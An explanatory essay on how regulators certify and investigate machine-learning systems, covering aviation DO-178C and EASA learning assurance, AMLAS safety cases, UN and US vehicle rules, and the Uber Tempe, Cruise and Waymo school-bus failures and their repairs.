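Road tests, inspection, proofs and monitors each give an assessor evidence about part of a system. An authority has to combine that evidence to decide whether to certify the system, usually before it has a service record. Aviation authorities have a strict procedure for doing this with ordinary software, but it doesn't work for neural networks.

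### Aircraft software and the trace from requirement to code

Aircraft designers begin by asking what would happen if each function failed. The answer determines the function's development assurance level (DAL), which runs from A for catastrophic failures to D for minor ones. Each level limits how often the function may fail. The last column of the table shows how long, by the 3/r rule, aircraft would have to fly without a failure to demonstrate that limit by testing alone.

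| Level | Worst result of a failure | Failures allowed per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

Nobody can fly an aircraft for three billion hours before certifying it, so authorities judge software mainly by how engineers wrote and checked it. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes the central demand of DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. Engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and their results. Every line of code should also trace back to a requirement. For example, if a warning must sound below 500 feet, a reviewer can find the line that compares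 the altitude with 500 and the tests that tried 499 and 501.

Engineers can't trace a neural network's individual weights or intermediate layers to written requirements, partly because, as Durand and colleagues explain, the network is opaque. Training also sets the weights from examples, so engineers would have to trace the examples to the requirements too.

Losing the trace is serious because the trace substitutes for the three billion hours of testing. Without it, the authority has to rely much more on testing, which is practical only at the lower levels. Durand and Dubois, who worked for the autonomous aircraft company Xwing, would accept that reliance. They propose treating the network as a black box and estimating its failure rate, much as engineers qualify hardware. In their example, a network that looks for the runway is allowed to miss it once in 10,000 approaches. It doesn't operate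 the controls, and conventional systems check its output. Completing 30,000 representative approaches without a miss would be enough to show that the network meets this limit. A function whose failure would be catastrophic could be allowed to fail only once in a billion approaches, so it would need three billion approaches without a failure.

The comparison with hardware only partly holds. A worn part may fail on any landing approach, but a network that misses a runway in low sun may miss it whenever the sun is low. The test result therefore depends heavily on which approaches the testers choose.

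According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. The association adds that calling a system AI doesn't justify less control or understanding. On that view, flying any number of approaches without error wouldn't make such a system suitable.

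### What European and American regulators accept

In the second issue of its concept paper on AI, dated March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said that it would initially accept learned components in aircraft only at level C or below, and would accept none at the two highest levels in air traffic software. EASA had little experience of such systems in operation, and there was not yet an accepted way to show compliance with some of its hardest objectives. It will revisit the limit as experience grows. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes lower a component's level by adding an independent backup, but EASA ruled this out for the parts of a learned component.

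The limit depends on the consequences of a failure, and only indirectly on how much the machine decides. EASA has a separate scale for the machine's role in decisions, from systems that assist people to "advanced automation", which may operate without human intervention. According to the concept paper, even a system that only gives advice can be safety-critical.

In place of the trace, EASA asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence about the data, the training and the finished model. Developers follow a W instead of a V. In the first half they train and check the model, and in the second they check the version that will run on the aircraft. One item of evidence is a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model may do in use than in testing. A simple bound at 95 per cent confidence, for n independent test images, is:

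error rate in use ≤ error rate in the test + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 30,000 images, the added margin is about 0.7 percentage points, which is much too large for a component that is allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 uses. Tighter formulas exist, but they also need the test images to represent the conditions of use, so the bound is only as reliable as the description of the operating domain.

Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C for a few uses, such as a classifier that reads runway signs. They say that standard verification and validation are not enough above that level. They offer their safety nets as a way to go beyond level C, but only for systems that have a complete table of correct answers, which a camera's perception model lacks.

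Most of this is still guidance. EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025, partly to bring the EU AI Act's requirements into aviation. They cover systems that assist people or work with them, and a second proposal will adapt them to particular parts of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to advanced automation and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

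The US Federal Aviation Administration set out its approach in a 2024 roadmap. It separates models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use, and plans to gain experience with low-risk uses first. Like EASA, it is counting on industry to write much of the detail.

The standard meant to provide that detail for machine learning in aircraft is late. The engineering societies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it, and it is known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's annual report (2026), issued that month, still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE plans a companion document on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

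### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

When no rule settles whether a system is safe enough, an authority can ask the developer to argue that it is. A safety case sets out the argument as a tree, with a claim such as "the detector meets its safety requirements" at the top. Each claim divides into narrower ones until every branch ends in evidence, such as a test report. The developer must also state the assumptions and the conditions in which each claim holds.

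*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a six-stage method for building the part of the case that covers a learned component. SMIRK's developers used AMLAS for their pedestrian detector. The paper's own example is a stop-sign detector, but the steps are the same, and the differences between signs and pedestrians show where the argument is weakest.

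Developers start by working out what the vehicle needs from the detector. For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues suggest asking how many signs a careful and competent driver would miss per 1,000 miles, then allowing for how many signs the car will pass. They conclude that the detector must find a sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of images, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position and report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of images. For pedestrians, developers would need to know how many people a careful driver fails to notice, but nobody has a reliable figure. The requirements therefore rest on an unclear standard, and so does every later stage of the case. AMLAS at least puts this on record, as an assumption that the vehicle's safety engineers identified the right requirements.

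In the second stage, developers turn those needs into scores that a tester can calculate. The stop-sign detector must reach 0.90 on a standard measure that combines missed signs, false sightings and badly placed boxes, and it must keep that score in rain, fog, glare and other conditions. Paterson and colleagues list six conditions with three or four settings each, which makes 1,728 combinations. A stop sign looks much the same everywhere, so a list of viewing conditions covers most of what can vary. Pedestrians look different from one another, so the developers of a pedestrian detector also have to list kinds of people, and the case then depends on their idea of who counts as a pedestrian. Doctors and engineers who applied AMLAS to a program that recommends sepsis treatment also found the first two stages hard, because they had to agree on what unsafe treatment was.

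The third stage covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the developers find that their images come from Germany and remove signs that British roads don't have. They also find too little heavy rain and add synthetic images. A separate team holds back one set of images for the final tests. These checks catch faults, but developers check completeness against their own list from the second stage. If that list omits wheelchair users, a dataset with no wheelchair users will pass.

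Then the developers train the model and log their choices and reasons. If several trained networks meet the requirements, the developers select the one with the best balance between missed signs and false sightings. One claim at this stage is that the model's parameters are appropriate for the safety requirements, and the log is the evidence for it. The log records how the developers obtained the weights, but they can't explain what the weights do, so this is where the case starts to rely on an opaque model. The retrained networks that D'Amour and colleagues compared would all have had much the same log.

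The fifth stage is verification by people independent of the developers. They test the model on difficult images, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light, and may add proofs. In the example, the target is to spot signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent driver. A verifier establishes how much simulated fog the network can tolerate on each image in the set. If the network tolerates more fog than the car will meet, the developers can argue that it is robust. Before relying on this argument, an assessor must also accept that the formula for fog resembles real fog, that the images represent the road, and that the driver in the comparison would have done no better. The second assumption is needed because the network is opaque, and someone who understood its rule would depend less on the choice of images. The third is needed because the standard is a comparison with a human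 driver.

The last stage concerns the model in the vehicle. The car's computer may need a compressed version with less precise weights, so the developers repeat the tests on that version and plan how to monitor it. Monitoring can reveal hazards that nobody listed at the start. One such hazard appeared during use of a program that helps to diagnose prostate cancer, which had been assessed with AMLAS. The program could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue, and its developers had to return to their original hazard analysis.

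### A driving model that follows instructions

AMLAS suits a component with one job and labelled examples. Some newer driving systems use a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and instructions in words into driving actions and a commentary. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for one of these systems, SimLingo, which drives in a simulator.

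Instructions create a hazard that a pedestrian detector doesn't have. For example, a passenger might tell the car to reverse when a child is behind it. Yu and colleagues listed nine situations, such as overtaking, changing lanes and reversing, and worked out what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. Ordinary hazard analysis would cover only these dangerous instructions, but they also listed the results of safe ones, because a car that refused every instruction would be useless. Their case has separate arguments that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones.

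Both claims require someone to decide which instructions are dangerous. Yu and colleagues conclude that this depends heavily on context and that instructions need explicit labels. "Overtake the lorry" is safe on an empty straight road and dangerous before a blind bend, but careful drivers would disagree about many cases in between. The researchers included safe instructions partly because SimLingo would otherwise collect too many penalty points, so a scoring system for comparing research projects in effect became part of the safety standard.

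Yu and colleagues say that explanations like SimLingo's commentary help passengers understand what the vehicle is doing. But Kroll warns that such a system will explain its mistakes just as plausibly, so an assessor should not assume that the commentary makes the model less opaque. The case is explicitly limited to the simulator, where other vehicles and pedestrians behave at random, and the researchers have left ambiguous and malicious instructions for later work. It sets out how to argue that such a car is safe, but much of the evidence has yet to be gathered.

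### What the UN rules ask of car manufacturers

The UN regulation approved in June 2026 applies the same approach to whole vehicles. Once it is in force, a manufacturer will have to satisfy an approval authority, which will audit the company's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding hazards, controlling changes and deciding when a version is ready. The authority will also review the safety case and consider tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation. The manufacturer will have to show that the simulations are credible, for example by repeating some of them on a track and comparing the results. After approval, it must monitor its vehicles in use and report safety problems.

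Fixed pass-or-fail tests therefore matter less than they do under the older lane-keeping regulation. Monitoring makes up for the fact that the best evidence about crashes arrives after the certification decision.

The drawback is that much more depends on the people who read the case. An audit can show that a company would probably notice a problem with wheelchair users and deal with it, but not that the detector recognises them. The authority must also judge the company's own interpretation of "competent and careful". Countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation generally accept one another's approvals, so approval from one lenient authority could allow a vehicle to be sold in many countries.

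### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, can test vehicles, investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. The standards cover things like brakes, lights and airbags, but none specifies how well an automated driving system must drive. A company that keeps the steering wheel and pedals can therefore certify a driverless car without any federal official assessing its driving. If it removes them, it may need an exemption from standards that assume a human driver. Some states, including California, require their own permits.

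The US federal government can't simply adopt "competent and careful" as a standard, because the law requires vehicle standards to be "stated in objective terms". In 1972 a federal appeals court rejected part of a rule on crash protection because the test dummy was specified too loosely for different testers to be sure of getting the same result. A description of a careful driver can certainly be too vague in the same way. Regulators therefore have to deal with the first difficulty in validating a learned system, the vagueness of human standards, and so far they have responded by setting no standard for driving ability.

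Self-certification works fairly well when a standard is objective, because the regulator can buy a car and repeat the test. A safety case is harder to fit into this system because it is an argument meant to persuade a sceptical reader. Companies such as Waymo write safety cases voluntarily, but no federal regulator has to accept them before the cars go on the road. The UN forum has drawn up a parallel set of rules for countries without approval authorities, though the United States would have to put them into its own law. The American system lets companies deploy sooner, which Waymo's record suggests can prevent injuries, but it offers less protection against a company whose system is worse than the company believes.

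### Testing weapons that select targets

Military testers have traditionally checked whether a weapon hits what its operator aims at, and left the operator's judgement to training and command. If the weapon selects the target, they have to test the judgement too. A literature review by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon's testers, lists a lack of agreement on policy, standards and metrics as one obstacle (*Test & Evaluation of AI-Enabled and Autonomous Systems*). The laws of war show why agreement is difficult. A commander must weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and experienced officers can reach different conclusions from the same facts, so testers have no agreed set of correct answers for scoring a machine's choices.

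The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording is vague in the same way as "careful and competent". One evaluator might expect an operator to approve every target, while another might accept a commander choosing the area and the hour. American diplomats told a UN meeting in 2018 that "appropriate" was meant to be flexible, since no single level suits every weapon. That is reasonable, but it lets each programme define the requirement it has to meet. The directive is firmer about change, requiring retesting if machine learning alters how a weapon operates.

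### Whether safety cases work

Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry wanted operators to show that they understood and controlled their own hazards, since they could follow a rulebook without doing either. Defenders of safety cases for AI argue similarly that nobody has written a full rulebook for learned drivers, and that waiting for one would delay useful systems. A safety case also lets critics see its assumptions. For example, AMLAS assumes that engineers identified the right requirements, which is a weak point, but readers can see it and ask who checked.

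Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, support the method but explain why it is hard to apply to AI. The traditional version assumes a precise specification, known ways to fail and components whose behaviour engineers understand. AI developers often lack all three, so they argue instead that their system is no worse than an existing one, which may be a group of people whom nobody ever formally certified. The claim that a vehicle is as safe as a human driver is an argument of this type, and it can be no stronger than the measurement of how safely humans drive.

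Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, because they look for evidence in favour and stop when they have enough. She would have them try to show that it is unsafe. This matters more for an opaque model than for ordinary software, because a developer can always produce another thousand images that the network labels correctly without including the ones that would reveal its faults, which nobody has thought of.

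The loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, supports the critics. It caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, a few years after contractors and officials had prepared a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that they had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork. They had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. A careful reader would have noticed this, so the failure was partly one of review. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", to remind people that they were looking for risks.

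There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Leveson complained that most publications explained how to write safety cases without testing whether they worked, and this is still largely true of the research on AMLAS. Engineers have completed the AMLAS process for a wildfire alert system, the sepsis program and SMIRK. Paterson and colleagues describe this as some evidence that the method is applicable, and list the choice of precise safety measures among the open questions. None of these projects shows that assessors reject more unsafe systems when they have an AMLAS case.

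There is no reliable way to calculate how convincing a case is. Suppose a case depends on 20 claims and an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If they are either all true or all false, it is 95 per cent. Most cases lie at some unknown point between the two. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined published methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and showed that the methods could give implausible results.

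On this evidence, a safety case helps to organise a decision but is a poor reason to trust it. Its value depends on whether an independent reviewer tries hard to find flaws in it. Researchers have begun using language models to search safety cases for gaps. This could help small authorities, but a model that reads only the document can't find a hazard that the developers left out and that nobody has met before.

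### Questions for the assessor

EASA (2026) gave aviation authorities a list of questions to put to applicants, including what a system should not be used for and which evidence an authority can review for itself. An assessor of any learned perception or decision model could add these:

1. Which people did the developers compare the system with, doing what task, and who measured them? If the answer is "a careful driver" with no data, the top of the case is an opinion.
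2. Who wrote the list of things the system must recognise, and has anyone who uses a wheelchair, rides a horse on the road or works in a high-visibility jacket looked for gaps in it?
3. For each claim about the model, is the evidence a test, a proof, an inspection or only a record of how the developers trained it?
4. What result would have stopped the release? If the developers chose the threshold after seeing the score, the test proves much less.
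5. Are the weights in the vehicle the ones that the testers used, including any compression, and what happens to the case after the next update?
6. Who had the job of proving the case wrong, who paid them, and what did they find?
7. Which assumptions will monitoring check, how many vehicles will be on the road before it could detect that one is false, and who has the power to stop them?

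## Investigating a failure and checking the repair

Some systems will fail on the road even after an authority has approved them. An investigator then has to decide whether a requirement was missing, the system violated a clear requirement, or the system met its requirements and caused harm anyway. That finding determines what engineers must change and who should be held responsible for the failure.

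| Finding | What has to change | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement covered the situation | The specification, then the data and tests based on it | Those who wrote and approved the specification |
| The system broke a clear requirement | The model, or the guard around it | Those who built it, tested it and judged that it complied |
| The system met its requirement and still caused harm | The requirement | Those who chose the requirement and accepted the risk |

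A repair based on the wrong diagnosis won't fix the failure. If a car brakes late because of the braking threshold its developers chose, a better pedestrian detector won't make it brake sooner. Investigators may also have good reason to report more than one finding about a single crash, and courts decide legal liability by their own rules.

To choose between the findings, the investigator looks for a requirement that predates the crash and covers the situation, then checks the logs against it. This doesn't work if the only requirement is to drive like a careful and competent human, because almost any crash can then count as a breach and the engineers learn nothing about what to fix. For a learned component, the investigator also has to check whether the training data included similar situations.

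### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crossing. An Uber employee sat at the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't assign blame. Its investigators used the car's logs to reconstruct how the system had labelled the woman and where it expected her to go.

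| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
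| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. It normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, none of which seemed to be heading into the car's path until it was too late.

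Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software did not by default predict that pedestrians would cross the road away from a crossing. It could predict such a path only from a person's measured movement, and only while it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

When the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Uber had limited both how hard the system could brake (7 m/s²) and how quickly the braking could build up (5 m/s³). Within those limits, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, the system also held off braking for a second while it checked the hazard and gave the employee a chance to act. After that second, the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the crash. In that case the system was designed to give an alert and slow the car gradually,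 and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

All three findings apply to this crash. The system had no requirement to expect people crossing the road outside marked crossings, although Uber trained its employees to watch for them and its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The perception model mislabelled the woman, although a specification ought to state explicitly how to label a person pushing a bicycle. The delay before braking worked as Uber had designed it.

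The logs recorded when each label changed, but engineers couldn't tell from them why the classifier chose "vehicle" over "bicycle". They could make such errors less dangerous without knowing the reason. If the software had kept the woman's earlier positions, it could have detected that something was moving towards the car's lane, however the classifier labelled it.

The NTSB took a similar view of responsibility. It gave the probable cause as the employee's failure to watch the road. She had been looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB said that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight and the woman's decision to cross there also contributed. Investigators expected an experimental system to misclassify things and criticised Uber for not managing that risk.

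### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. It started moving again 0.05 seconds later to pull over, and dragged her about six metres at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise (2024) published a report by its lawyers together with a partly redacted analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the system had the pedestrian's position wrong and misclassified the collision as a side impact. The system was designed to respond to a side impact by pulling over to the outermost lane, not by making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but because of a map error, the system didn't classify the spot as a place to stop. The car halted only because its wheels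 slipped against the pedestrian's body and the software detected a fault in the car's motion.

The car's error was in locating the woman. Unlike in Tempe, the changing labels did not affect what the car did after the impact, because it treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) placed the fault in the subsystem that detects collisions and selects a response. The car should have stayed still, but the subsystem selected the wrong response. On this account, the system broke a clear requirement, and the repair was to improve the subsystem.

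*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) draws a broader conclusion from the same evidence. It argues that the car should not have moved without permission from Cruise's remote staff, because it had recently tracked a pedestrian, probably hit her and then lost track of her. The staff connected to the car only after it had started to pull over. Koopman's diagnosis is that the system lacked a requirement to stay put until someone had checked. Adding that requirement is a stronger repair, because it would protect a trapped person even when the collision detector is wrong.

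How the car compared with a human driver depended on the moment being examined. Exponent calculated that a reasonable driver would probably have hit the woman too. She landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, and people take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect. But an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking. Koopman points out that the car could have avoided her if it had started to brake as she landed, and criticises the analysis for changing its standard of comparison.

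The investigation also depended on what Cruise told officials. California suspended the company's permit on 24 October and accused it of failing to disclose the dragging. The lawyers found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators on 3 October, the day after the crash. Staff intended to let a video "speak for itself" and did not mention the dragging. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. An investigator should ask for the raw logs rather than rely on a briefing.

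### Waymo and stopped school buses

The rule for school buses is much clearer than the standard for careful driving. In Texas, drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to do this.

Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this problem before. Then a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove past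 its flashing lights. The repair made the cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of its way. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

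Even a perfect November repair might not have prevented this failure, because the car stopped, asked an assistant for help, and then acted on a wrong answer. Different people would therefore be responsible for it. To prevent a repeat, Waymo would have to improve the assistants' work or stop a single mistaken reply from overriding the signals on the bus.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It said that most of the incidents reported in its first investigation had happened after Waymo finished installing the repair, and that it would look for the causes. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin had documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. In one violation, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was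 crossing the street.

*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation.

Although the rule was clear, Waymo's safety board still looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, so a car that did the same would look normal compared with the average driver. But it would still have broken the law, and a careful and competent driver would have waited.

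### Why a repair is hard to confirm

Retraining changes weights that a network uses for many different images, so correcting one mistake can create others. The linear classifier with 150,528 weights shows how. If it misses a pedestrian in image x, a training step adds a small multiple, η, of each brightness value to the matching weight. The score of any other image x′ then changes too, by at least

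η × Σ xᵢx′ᵢ

Brightness values are never negative, so this step can't lower any image's score and will raise nearly all of them. Suppose it raises the missed pedestrian's score from −1 to 1. A picture of the same street when empty might overlap with that image enough for its score to rise by 1.8. If it scored −1.5 before, it now scores 0.3, and the classifier reports a pedestrian on an empty road. Developers can add pictures of empty streets to the training, but training on those also lowers the scores of pictures with pedestrians. In a deep network, a training step can raise or lower other images' scores, and nobody can work out these changes by reading the weights.

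A better overall score can hide new errors introduced by a repair. If a network made 1,000 errors on a test set and makes 900 after retraining, it may have fixed 100 errors and introduced none, or fixed 500 and introduced 400. Waymo's August release had a side effect of this kind, though the update may not have involved retraining. Its engineers changed how the cars predict the behavior of other road users, and the cars began to break a rule about buses.

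A repair may also fix the recorded crash without fixing similar ones. Uber ran its September 2018 software on a simulation of the Tempe crash. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, braked and avoided her. The repair worked on this crash, but the engineers knew about it when they wrote the software, so the simulation was a weak test of whether the car would avoid other pedestrians, such as a man pushing a pram.

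The company also removed the one-second delay it had added to prevent needless braking. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, whereas the car in Tempe had been travelling at about 44 mph.

Cruise said that its update would have kept the car still on 2 October. The recall covered only what its cars did after a collision, whereas NHTSA had been investigating more broadly whether they took enough care around pedestrians in the road. Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/r rule, a fleet would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles with the new software without such a collision to confirm the repair on the road.

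### Regression suites and scenario variation

Developers can catch some side effects with a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that they rerun on every new version. The suite should include past crashes and near misses as well as ordinary driving. Developers need to compare the results case by case, because a total would hide the 400 new errors in the example above. A pass shows that the new version still handles the situations in the suite, but it is weaker evidence about other situations, particularly if the developers tuned the model until it passed. Keeping some of the tests secret from them reduces this problem.

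Waymo's August release could have passed a school bus test that ended when the car stopped, because the fault was that cars set off again too soon. A useful test would have required the car to stay stopped until the bus retracted its stop arm. That test is easy to score, since the scorer only has to check whether the car moved before then. A test based on the Tempe crash is harder to score because someone first has to decide how early a careful driver would have braked.

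Testers can check whether a repair covers similar cases by varying the recorded case. Volvo did this for its emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving and reconnected after the crash. According to the NTSB, Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, with different walking speeds and angles. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed, so it tested the braking much more thoroughly than the perception.

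Twenty variations are also too few to show that failures are rare. Even if a car passes all 20, and they are a fair sample of road conditions, a tester can rule out only failure rates above about 14 per cent. It takes about 300 passes to rule out a rate above 1 per cent. Simulation makes 300 runs practical, but someone still has to choose what to vary. If the bicycle's wheels cause the classifier's error and the tests vary only the walking speed, extra runs won't reveal the problem.

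### Staged release and restricted operation

In a staged release, a company puts new software into a few vehicles first and extends it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. Cruise installed its repair in cars with human supervisors before any driverless ones. Uber restarted on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two employees in each car. Starting small exposes fewer people to a new fault and reveals common faults quickly.

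Rare faults can easily get through a trial on a small part of the fleet. In October 2025 NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. The 12 citations came over about seven weeks, or about one for every 1.2 million miles. If Waymo had tried the August release on 5 per cent of its fleet, it would have waited about 12 weeks, on average, for the first citation, and would have needed about 36 weeks for a 95 per cent chance of at least one. The actual release followed this pattern, since Waymo deployed it broadly in mid-September and the first known incident came on 22 September. A trial in July would also have met very few school buses.

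Waymo installed the repair in stages over 12 days, in which the fleet would have driven about 3.4 million miles. If half of those miles were on the new software, then by the same arithmetic, the cars running it would probably have received only one or two citations even if the repair was useless. Seeing no citations over those days would have been little evidence that the repair worked.

When engineers have no repair they trust, they can narrow the operating domain instead. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on roads with higher speed limits. The full remedy wasn't ready, so the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. Such a restriction is a written rule, so an inspector can check the fleet's location records to see whether the cars stay within it.

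Austin's schools had asked for this kind of restriction, requesting that Waymo keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. Topka, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it would comply. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined, saying its software fixes were sufficient. With a pause, Waymo would have lost some of its busiest hours, and some passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who also pass school buses. But it would have protected children from Waymo's cars at those times whatever the cause of the violations, including a wrong answer from a remote assistant.
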